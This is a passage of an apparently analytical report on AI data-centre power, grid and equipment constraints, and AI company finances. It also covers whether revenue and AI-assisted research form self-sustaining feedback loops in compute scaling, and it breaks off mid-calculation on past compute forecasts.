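A training run draws less power than the largest sites can supply, and both amounts are small compared with the whole sector's power.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares sites by IT power, the capacity available to computing equipment. New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, was the largest known site in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 had 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. About 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three is uncertain.

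The order could also change if the ranking included power for cooling and other overhead. By default, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Amazon and 1.4 for other operators. Total power would then be 1.24 GW for New Carlisle and 1.32 GW for Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has less IT power than New Carlisle but ranks first by computing capacity, so its equipment must perform more operations per watt.

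According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for IT power at a single site has grown 2.3× a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a 43% annual improvement in computation per watt, close to the 40% that Epoch AI found for leading chips.

Planned sites imply slower growth in power. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, a doubling in 16 months rather than ten. But Epoch AI includes planned sites only once construction has started, so projects that start soon could still raise the record for 2028.

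The AI sector had about 30 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. OpenAI's 1.9 GW was about 6% of that. Using satellite tracking, the International Energy Agency (IEA) found that the capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months, equivalent to at least doubling each year.

Published totals for electricity use usually cover all data centres, including those that host websites and business software. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the IEA puts the world total for 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), an average of 55 GW. The total grew 17% in 2025, while consumption at AI-focused sites grew 50%. The IEA projects a total of 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity.

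| What draws the power | Power | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's training run, 2025 | about 0.25 GW | average draw, if it used all of Colossus |
| Largest known site, November 2026 | 1.04 GW | capacity for computing equipment |
| All AI data centres, late 2025 | about 30 GW | capacity |
| All data centres, 2025 | 55 GW | average draw |

Training Grok 4 used 310 GWh, less than a thousandth of the electricity that data centres used in 2025. Finding hundreds of megawatts in one place at one time is much harder than supplying the total energy for one run.

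Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They added up the power of installed equipment using shipment data. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The forecast is most sensitive to how AI servers run during inference. Raising both their idle power and their utilisation from 20% to 30% adds 133 TWh with the same number of servers.

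Planners also need to know how much grid capacity data centres require, which is much higher than their average draw. Data centres use only about half of the grid connection they request because they keep spare capacity for failures and maintenance. The 649 TWh averages 74 GW, so Smith and colleagues calculate that data centres would need 148 GW of connections.

Estimates of data centres' total electricity use differ widely. McCarthy (2026) reports an Energy Institute figure of nearly 313 TWh for American data centres in 2025, almost 40% of the world total. That implies about 800 TWh worldwide, far above the IEA's 485 TWh. For 2030, the Berkeley forecast for the United States alone is 68% of the IEA's projection for the world. Forecasts have also risen quickly. The range for 2030 in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) is 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios.

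### Why power takes longer than buildings

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Build times range from just over one year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track each site from the first site work until it reaches one gigawatt. The estimate excludes projects that never start and time spent waiting for permission or a grid connection before work begins. Epoch AI also dates each milestone to the earliest date by which it expects the site to have reached it.

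Much of the electrical equipment takes longer. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) is the source for the delivery and waiting times in the last three rows below.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Building a gigawatt-scale data centre | about 2 years |
| Delivery of a transformer | 2–3 years |
| Delivery of a gas turbine | about 5 years |
| Waiting for a grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places |

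A site can therefore open in two years only if its developer secured power early or generates it on site. As developers plan more sites, they order more equipment and apply for more grid connections, which lengthens the queues and delays new sites. Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025.

xAI avoided the queue by using mobile gas turbines for most of Colossus's power while it trained Grok 4. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, notes that the company brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. Other American developers have since planned their own gas plants, but when the IEA checked satellite images, only about a fifth of these projects had started clearing land or building.

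On-site generation also requires extra equipment, because an AI data centre's power draw can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, and the power plant has to keep running when a turbine fails. The IEA calculates that developers must build 30–70% more gas capacity than the site's demand, so a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators. Batteries can absorb the fast swings. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply perhaps 15–27 GW of data-centre power by 2030, mostly in the United States.

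Higher electricity prices do little to discourage developers. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, Grok 4's electricity cost $25 million to $62 million, out of a total of $490 million. The IEA estimates that a new advanced AI data centre, including its chips, costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, while a year's electricity for a gigawatt at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour would cost about $1.8 billion. A developer loses far more from leaving the chips idle than from paying extra for power, which is one reason Ostrovsky thinks American power supply will probably keep up with demand.

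Electricity prices matter more to households, and therefore to politics. The evidence on whether data centres raise household bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a Berkeley study which found that states whose electricity use grew faster tended to have lower prices, because utilities could spread fixed costs over more sales. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres use an unusually large share of electricity, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

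More recent figures are less favourable. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity prices were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase, or 19 percentage points, to data centres. Some industry observers instead blame the grid operator's flawed demand forecasts. They note that prices rose no faster than the national average in Texas, where data centres have also grown quickly but pricing depends less on forecasts.

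Pollution is another source of opposition. After xAI installed its turbines in Memphis, nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in nearby neighbourhoods, according to an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers.

Opposition and permitting problems have already stopped or delayed large data-centre projects. The Week's *Data centers*, a digest of press reports, says that regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply Oracle's Project Jupiter. Oracle then issued a force majeure notice, which protects a company financially when events outside its control keep it from meeting a contract. In Finland, Google halted work on two data centres after a local outcry led to an environmental review. Goldman Sachs estimates that developers may complete only half of planned data-centre capacity in the near term.

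A lack of chips could delay even a site with enough power. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last at least until the end of 2027.

### Construction in late 2026

Construction starts give an early sign of whether these obstacles are slowing the build-out, because a data centre that opens today was decided on about two years ago. Cleanview (2026), which sells data on American data centres, uses monthly satellite images to record when foundations are laid and steel goes up. In November 2026 it counted 58 GW under construction and 65 GW in operation.

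| Period in 2026 | Capacity started | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 11.7 GW (a record) | 96 |
| July to September | 8.4 GW | 65 |
| October | 4.6 GW | – |

The 28% fall in the third quarter came from fewer starts, since the average building was slightly larger than in the second quarter. But the total was 55% higher than a year earlier. October was the second-largest month on record. If November and December match it, the fourth quarter will set a record of about 14 GW.

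Quarterly figures depend heavily on when a few very large projects begin. Three buildings in West Virginia, Michigan and Texas made up 1.6 GW of October's total. If their developers had started them a month earlier, the third-quarter fall would have been 14%. A single weak quarter or strong month is therefore poor evidence of a lasting slowdown or a recovery.

Political opposition could have a larger effect. Cleanview counts nine states where the governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause on data centres. These states hold 41% of the country's planned data-centre capacity. Most of the pledges would affect only projects that have not started, so the 58 GW under construction could largely go ahead. Data centres take about two years to build, so a pause that began in early 2027 would mainly reduce the capacity that opens from 2029. Developers could also move projects to other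 states, and governors may not fully carry out their pledges.

If developers finish all 58 GW, the United States will have about 123 GW of data centres. That is most of the 148 GW of grid connections in the Berkeley forecast for 2030, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of capacity.

### Training across several sites

A developer can reduce the power it needs in any one place by splitting a training run between sites. Each site trains a copy of the model on part of every batch, and the sites combine their gradients over fibre-optic cables before updating the parameters. The gradients for a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes at 16-bit precision, so the sites need very fast links or a method that exchanges data less often.

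Google's data centres are well suited to this. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes Google clusters around Omaha and Columbus, each with several campuses. By an outside estimate, the Columbus cluster has more than 1 GW of power, about half of it for AI.

Splitting a training run across sites matters more as the power a run needs approaches the output of a large power plant. The largest American plant can generate about 7 GW, and Ostrovsky projects that training could require 10 GW by the end of the decade. Epoch AI has analysed a 10 GW run split across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would need about 0.8 GW, roughly what Abilene has now. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they use such a widely spread network.

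Splitting a training run across sites lets the developer use spare capacity in several regions that could not host the whole run alone, and a pause in one state no longer stops the run. Splitting does not reduce the total power the run needs, and each site still needs turbines, transformers and a grid connection.

Data centres could also free up grid capacity by partly shutting down at peak times. Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, so most of their capacity sits unused the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25% in this way, which is equivalent to turning everything off for about 22 hours a year. Operators rarely do this today because pausing such large loads is technically difficult, particularly during training.

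### Whether AI can ease its own energy limit

Compute and energy would form a reinforcing loop only if better AI increased the supply of power or the computation done per joule, and so made the next training run larger. The effect would have to be very strong to remove the power limit completely. If training compute grows 5× a year and run length grows 1.4×, computation per joule would have to rise 3.6× a year to keep power constant. Chip efficiency has been improving about 1.34× a year.

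Growing demand would quickly cancel out one-time energy savings. If AI eliminated all the power used for cooling and conversion at a site with a PUE of 1.2, the site's consumption would fall by 17%, but at 2.2× annual growth it would return to its old level in less than three months.

In the most ambitious claim about grids, IEA analysts argue in the energy magazine RiEnergia that remote sensors and AI-based management could let existing power lines carry up to 175 GW more, possibly exceeding the growth in data centres' power needs to 2030. The IEA presents this as what existing applications could achieve if the electricity sector adopted them widely, not as a measurement of capacity AI has already freed. Extra line capacity helps only where it connects a data centre to a plant with power to spare.

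The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that consumers use worldwide, if users overcome barriers to adoption. But it also estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1–4% in the same year, which could cancel the saving. Much of the saving would also be in fuel for factories, vehicles and buildings, so it would not shorten the wait for electrical transformers.

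Adoption has been slow. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills is their largest barrier, and open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. Ostrovsky adds that many of the potential savings would come from conventional machine learning rather than the large language models behind the growth in training compute. Larger training runs may therefore contribute little to those savings.

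The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year through better software and hardware. Total consumption did not fall, because people used AI more and moved to tasks such as video generation and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. The IEA's figure doesn't measure how much AI itself contributed to the improvement. Epoch AI finds that gains in chip efficiency are broadly consistent with a trend that began decades before AI could help with chip design. If AI were already speeding up those gains substantially, the trend should have become steeper.

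Some models of the loop assume the link they are supposed to explain. Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, describes a reinforcing loop in which AI increases the demand for energy and also improves the grids that supply it. The model has two main equations for this:

E = αC

dICC/dt = βf(C)

Here E is the energy demand from AI, C is the amount of computation, ICC is an index of how deeply AI is embedded in infrastructure, and α and β are constants. More computation raises both energy demand and the index, but the index does not appear in any equation for energy or computation, so the equations leave out part of the loop that the text describes. Nogay calls the model conceptual and its numerical values illustrative.

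*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds AI to an established model of energy and the economy. The model calculates electricity demand by multiplying the amount of computation by the energy per operation. Without further efficiency gains, American AI data centres would use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. Faster gains reduce these figures sharply, but the researchers set the rate of improvement in advance, so the model cannot test whether AI causes the improvement. They find that demand depends much more on income growth than on the price of computing.

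Koomey and Masanet, who have long studied data-centre energy, conclude in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that knowledge of how deployed AI affects particular sectors and the wider economy is "in its infancy". AI may already save energy at individual companies, but a few such cases would not show that the savings are large enough to speed up the growth of compute.

AI companies' spending offers a more direct route to additional power. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) quotes the agency's head, Fatih Birol, describing AI as "becoming an energy maker" because it supports new reactors, flexible data centres and long-duration storage. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. Data-centre operators' conditional agreements to buy power from small modular reactors, a new kind of compact nuclear plant, rose from 25 GW at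 the end of 2024 to 45 GW in 2026. These projects depend on the companies' money and need for electricity, not on AI improving reactor design or grid operation. The nuclear agreements will relieve the shortage only if developers meet the conditions and build the plants.

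## Feedback loops through revenue and AI research

AI companies can sign contracts for reactors and data centres because customers pay for their models and investors expect many more customers. If better models bring in more money and that money buys more compute, scaling helps pay for itself. There may be a second loop in research, where AI systems help people find better training methods. Economists have a test for the strength of such loops.

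### The test for feedback

AI scaling forms a feedback loop if a model's output returns as an input, for example if the model brings in revenue that pays for a larger one. A larger model's need for more chips, data and electricity does not create a loop by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. The loop's strength is the product of its links' elasticities, so there is no loop if any of them is zero. Suppose 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.5%, 1% more revenue raises investment in compute by 1%, and 1% more compute raises capability by 0.8%. The strength is then 0.5 × 1 × 0.8, or 0.4. In the simplest case, the strengths of loops that feed the same quantity add up.

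These loops act on the speed of improvement, so percentage growth stays constant at a strength of one, where doubling a quantity also doubles its speed of improvement. Percentage growth slows if the strength is below one, because the speed less than doubles, and rises if the strength is above one. The table shows a quantity that starts growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, with all outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, held fixed.

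| Loop strength | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 2 | Growth in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4× | 1.8× | 1.6× |
| 1.0 | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| 1.2 | 3.5× | 5.2× | 12× |

Cunningham and colleagues call the case in the last row self-sustaining acceleration. If the strength stayed at 1.2, the quantity would become infinite after about four and a half years. No real quantity can do that, so the strength must eventually fall, and the acceleration may be temporary.

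A feedback loop with a strength below one still adds to growth, but outside inputs must keep rising for growth to stay steady. Fast growth is therefore poor evidence of a strong loop, since training compute could grow fivefold a year for a decade with almost no feedback if outside investors kept raising their spending fast enough.

A feedback loop produces faster growth when its delay is shorter. If each trip around the loop doubles a quantity, a six-month trip gives fourfold growth a year, while a two-year trip gives 1.4-fold. Software improvements can feed back within weeks or months, but a large data centre takes about two years to build. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model of AI research, along with the gain from more capable AI and the rate at which further progress gets harder.

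### From better models to revenue to compute

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), describes the feedback loop between revenue and compute as the company's business model. Annualised revenue grew tenfold between 2023 and 2025, Friar reports, from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, while the company's power capacity grew 9.5-fold. Friar concludes that revenue "directly tracks available compute".

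On a logarithmic scale, revenue grew 1.02 times as much as compute, which looks like an elasticity of about one. But three year-end figures cannot show which caused which. More compute let OpenAI serve more customers, expected demand led it to rent more compute, and better algorithms made the same compute more valuable. The elasticity of revenue with respect to compute alone is probably lower.

Anthropic's figures are more detailed because the company published its accounts before its initial public offering (IPO). The first-half figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and the 2025 compute bill comes from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives revenue for 2025 and the increase in compute costs over nine months, from which the third-quarter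 bill can be calculated.

| Anthropic | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 159% |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.95 billion | 55% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | 58% |

Anthropic's revenue covered less than two-thirds of its compute costs in 2025, but in 2026 it covered all of them and left money for salaries and other costs. The company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year is a poor guide to the business, because much of it is an accounting charge that grows when the company's valuation rises.

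In the third quarter, OpenAI still spent about twice what it earned, with an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues is partly due to accounting. The Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) notes that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

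OpenAI's sales in late 2026 give some evidence that model quality affects revenue. Sales surged after the company launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled at about $50 billion a year through October and November. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the stall largely to the weak reception of GPT-6.2 and puts revenue nearly 20% below the company's target.

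However, customers compare a model with its rivals. Anthropic gained much of its revenue in coding, where OpenAI has been trying to catch up. When one developer's better model takes customers from another, the feedback loop looks strong for the developer that gains them, but the industry as a whole may have little more to spend on compute.

### Earnings and expectations

A developer can pay for compute with money from customers or from investors who expect customers later, and either source can form a feedback loop. Customers pay only after a model works well enough to sell. Investors can pay years earlier, which lets compute grow faster than revenue, but they can also stop suddenly when their expectations change.

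OpenAI's funding depends mainly on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development alone in 2025, against revenue of $13.07 billion. In March 2026 investors gave it $122 billion, more than nine times the previous year's revenue.

OpenAI has repeatedly raised its forecasts of cash use. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) lists successive forecasts for 2026 of about $8 billion, $17 billion and $25 billion. By December the company was on track to use $45 billion that year and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). OpenAI also expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which would cover much more of its spending.

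Even Anthropic relies on investors to expand. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds of Anthropic's November offering at a record $81.3 billion. Existing shareholders sold a small part of the shares on offer, so the company received about $79 billion before fees. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) also reports a private sale of $26 billion to companies including Google, Amazon and Nvidia. The two sales together would pay for about 2.7 years of compute at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending.

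Both companies have promised to spend much more than that. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI has agreed to spend around $750 billion by the end of the decade, or 15 years of revenue at its November rate. These contracts make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

The commitments also add a delay to the feedback loop, because OpenAI has to secure computing capacity years in advance. Friar says this sometimes leaves the company with more capacity than it is using. OpenAI tries to limit the risk by signing flexible contracts and committing money in stages. If revenue falls short, a developer may still owe money for data centres that it ordered when its forecasts were higher.

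Expectations can also reverse the loop. Share prices fell after the report on OpenAI's missed target, with SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, losing as much as 10% in Tokyo. The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* reports that OpenAI was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first planning to raise at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. The setback need not reduce OpenAI's compute soon, because the company had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough for almost three years at its 2026 rate of cash use.

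### A trillion dollars a year

OpenAI and Anthropic do not fund most new data centres. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts worldwide AI investment at about $1 trillion, or 0.9% of world economic output. The two developers' combined revenue in the third quarter was equivalent to $108 billion a year.

The usual measure of AI investment is the capital spending of the largest American cloud companies, about $794 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs' economists add private and foreign companies and subtract what the cloud companies were already spending in 2022, because they assume nearly all the increase since then is for AI. Two other methods, one based on company profits and the other on government and trade data, gave similar totals.

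The cloud companies pay for much of this spending from older businesses such as advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud services. That money comes from outside AI, except where AI has raised those businesses' profits. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending already takes most of the leading cloud companies' operating profits, so further growth will depend more on AI revenue or borrowing.

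So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Together they used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with a combined fifth of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples. Within five years, they hold about 80% of it. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry.

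Epoch AI calculates that for training compute to keep growing fourfold a year, total investment would have to more than double annually, even with cheaper chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of the world's present output. Goldman Sachs forecasts much slower growth, to 1.4% of output in 2028. Reinvested AI revenue could sustain the faster growth only if AI made the whole economy grow much more quickly.

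### Debt and circular financing

Borrowing covers part of the gap between investment and earnings. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies are on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. The AI sector as a whole is borrowing more than most governments do in a year.

In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England warned that this financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that stress in one area has become more likely to spread to others, as quoted in The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

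Financing is circular when a supplier funds a customer's purchases of its products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker records $10 billion of sales, the developer has more compute, and both companies may rise in value, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend $110 billion on Amazon's cloud service and $111 billion on Google's.

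Such deals can speed up scaling because they give the developer chips it can use to earn money from outside customers. They also concentrate risk, because if the developer's revenue falls short, its supplier can lose both a large customer and the value of its investment, leaving it with less money for other projects.

The Bank put the large cloud companies' exposure from debt and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. According to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026), the Bank said these arrangements could come under strain if forecasts of AI revenue fell, and that some private lenders had already become more selective. Higher borrowing costs would make it harder to fund compute on the basis of expected revenue, even if the models kept improving.

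Evidence of harm outside the sector is still limited. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little sign that AI borrowing was crowding out other businesses or governments. In November, the Bank said that falls in AI-related share prices had so far had only limited effects on other markets.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The second loop needs no new money or chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of this loop as a product of three numbers:

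strength = return to research × research gain per index point × index response to efficiency

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. It accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. If progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The researchers assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

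The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. A 1% increase in training compute raises it by about 0.065 points, and the researchers assume that a 1% gain in efficiency does the same. In the formula's units, this response is 6.5.

The loop reaches a strength of one if each index point raises research productivity by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. A 1% gain in efficiency then adds 0.065 points, which raises research effort by about 1% and leads to another 1% gain.

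To estimate the actual gain, the researchers compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A gain of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold increase in productivity.

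The estimated strength is therefore 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. That is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but would still be a substantial amplifier. If a company raised its research effort by 1% through hiring, efficiency would eventually rise by about 2.4%.

### The weakest inputs

The 9% is the least reliable number in this calculation. The researchers consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, since it comes from employees' own judgement. In a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would mean 2–4% per point over the same 16 points. Total research output also rises by less than the speed of individual tasks, because research needs compute as well as labour.

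However, the average could understate the recent gain. If the first eight of the 16 points added nothing and the last eight accounted for the whole fourfold gain, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, but nobody has measured it model by model.

Another suggested way to estimate the gain from spending assumes that a company minimises its costs. The gain then equals the share of its research budget spent on running AI systems as researchers, multiplied by a number for how well extra capability substitutes for running more copies of a model. Estimates from 2023 put that number at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. At 0.15, it would have to spend the whole budget. No company has published its share, and the estimates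 are old, so this method gives only a rough reason to doubt that the loop is already strong.

The return to research depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which is disputed. The next table holds the growth of research effort fixed at threefold a year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2× | 0.6 | 24% |
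| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, the 9% estimate is high enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But if research effort also grew tenfold a year, the return would fall back to 1 and the threshold would again be 15%. Effort may well be growing more than threefold a year now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

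The third input, the index response of 6.5, is the best measured. It comes from many models, and the relationship has looked steady over a wide range of compute. However, the estimate rests on the assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale, and the index measures benchmark performance rather than research ability.

### Newer evidence of a speed-up

Anthropic has published some less subjective measures, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This is weak evidence of faster research, since AI can write long code that adds little. Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

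Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on well-defined optimisation problems. The companies that develop these models also report low success rates on complex debugging.

In an experiment published in July 2026, METR tested whether spending more on AI agents that do research keeps producing results. The agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The result comes from one task and may not hold for newer models.

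AI may also speed up only some parts of research. For example, if software already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, even a very capable AI can at most double its speed. If progress on other parts stays slow, those parts eventually limit overall progress, and growth returns to its earlier pace. Faster progress on algorithms could also raise benchmark scores without making models more useful to customers, which would do little to strengthen the revenue feedback loop.

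### Whether experiments limit the loop

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A company whose AI systems did the work of a million researchers might still progress only slightly faster if those systems all had to wait for the same data centre.

The dispute is about how easily labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when two inputs are useful mainly in combination. The table shows how much research output would rise if labour grew and compute for experiments stayed fixed, assuming that labour and compute start with equal shares of the research budget.

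| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 270× |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, adding labour while compute stays fixed can't more than double output, but there is no such ceiling if the elasticity is 2. Economists have tried to estimate the elasticity at AI companies from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

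One reason to expect a tight limit is that some of the most important methods have shown their full benefit only in large training runs. Researchers may have to test such methods at scale, and the tests would become more expensive as frontier models grow.

Cunningham and colleagues counter that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their growing compute gave them reason to look for such methods. With a fixed supply of chips, people or AI systems could instead search for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

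A company could help settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The limit would matter most if AI labour grew much faster than the supply of chips. OpenAI roughly tripled its total data-centre capacity in 2025, so it could provide more chips for both human researchers and AI systems. That growth depended on the revenue feedback loop.

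### How the loops combine

Cunningham and colleagues combine research and money in a single condition. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs if the sum of three strengths is greater than one:

1. The research loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and AI then improves the algorithms.
2. The money loop through training, in which capability raises income, and income pays for training compute and data.
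3. The money loop through research, in which income pays for the compute that runs experiments and AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms.

Each loop can have a strength below one while their strengths add up to more than one. Income can mean the output of a whole economy or the budget of one company.

Nobody has estimated the full condition, but the paper's numbers allow a rough illustration for one company. The research loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the two money loops would have to supply the remaining 0.4. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were 55% of its research and development costs in 2025. If compute makes up a similar share of the company's research spending, each index point would have to raise its budget by about 4%, leaving data aside.

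The best score on the index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so better models alone would have to make budgets grow about 1.7-fold a year. Revenue at AI companies has grown around threefold a year, so the condition would hold if better models caused about half of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. If AI makes researchers only twice as productive, instead of four times, better models would have to cause almost 90% of that revenue growth.

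This illustration probably makes acceleration look too easy, because it assumes that 10% more money always increases investment in compute by 10%. The model has no separate variable for energy, but energy affects this link between money and compute. If shortages raise the price of power, equipment and chips so that 10% more money buys only 5% more compute, the two money loops are half as strong. Each index point would then have to raise the budget by about 8%. Waits for grid connections also lengthen the delay in both loops.

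When a developer runs short of useful text, extra training compute raises capability by less, which weakens the revenue feedback loop through training. Developers can use revenue to buy new data, but they cannot quickly enlarge the stock of human writing. The research loop would also weaken if better algorithms needed more data to improve a model.

Because of the delays, these constraints may not take effect immediately. AI systems could speed up research within months on chips a company already has, while revenue from better models might take years to become new data centres. Research could then accelerate for a time and slow down again until more compute became available.

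## Whether past growth shows that scaling will continue

Many forecasts take the growth in training compute since 2012 as evidence that AI scaling will continue for years. The argument needs five premises:

1. Training compute has grown exponentially.
2. The causes of that growth will persist.
3. No physical or financial limit will bind soon.
4. Developers will keep choosing to scale.
5. More compute will keep producing better models.

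The trend data directly show only that training compute grew about 5× a year on average in the past. Whether that growth continues depends on chip factories, budgets and policy, which the data don't measure.

### The record of past forecasts

OpenAI's 2018 finding that compute doubled every 3.4 months was a fair description of the years from 2012 to 2017 and a very poor guide to the years after. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, gives the original estimate for AlphaGo Zero, released in October 2017, as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Extending the trend by 93 months, to July 2025, gives:

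1.6 × 10²³ × 2^(93 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 2.7 × 10³¹ FLOP

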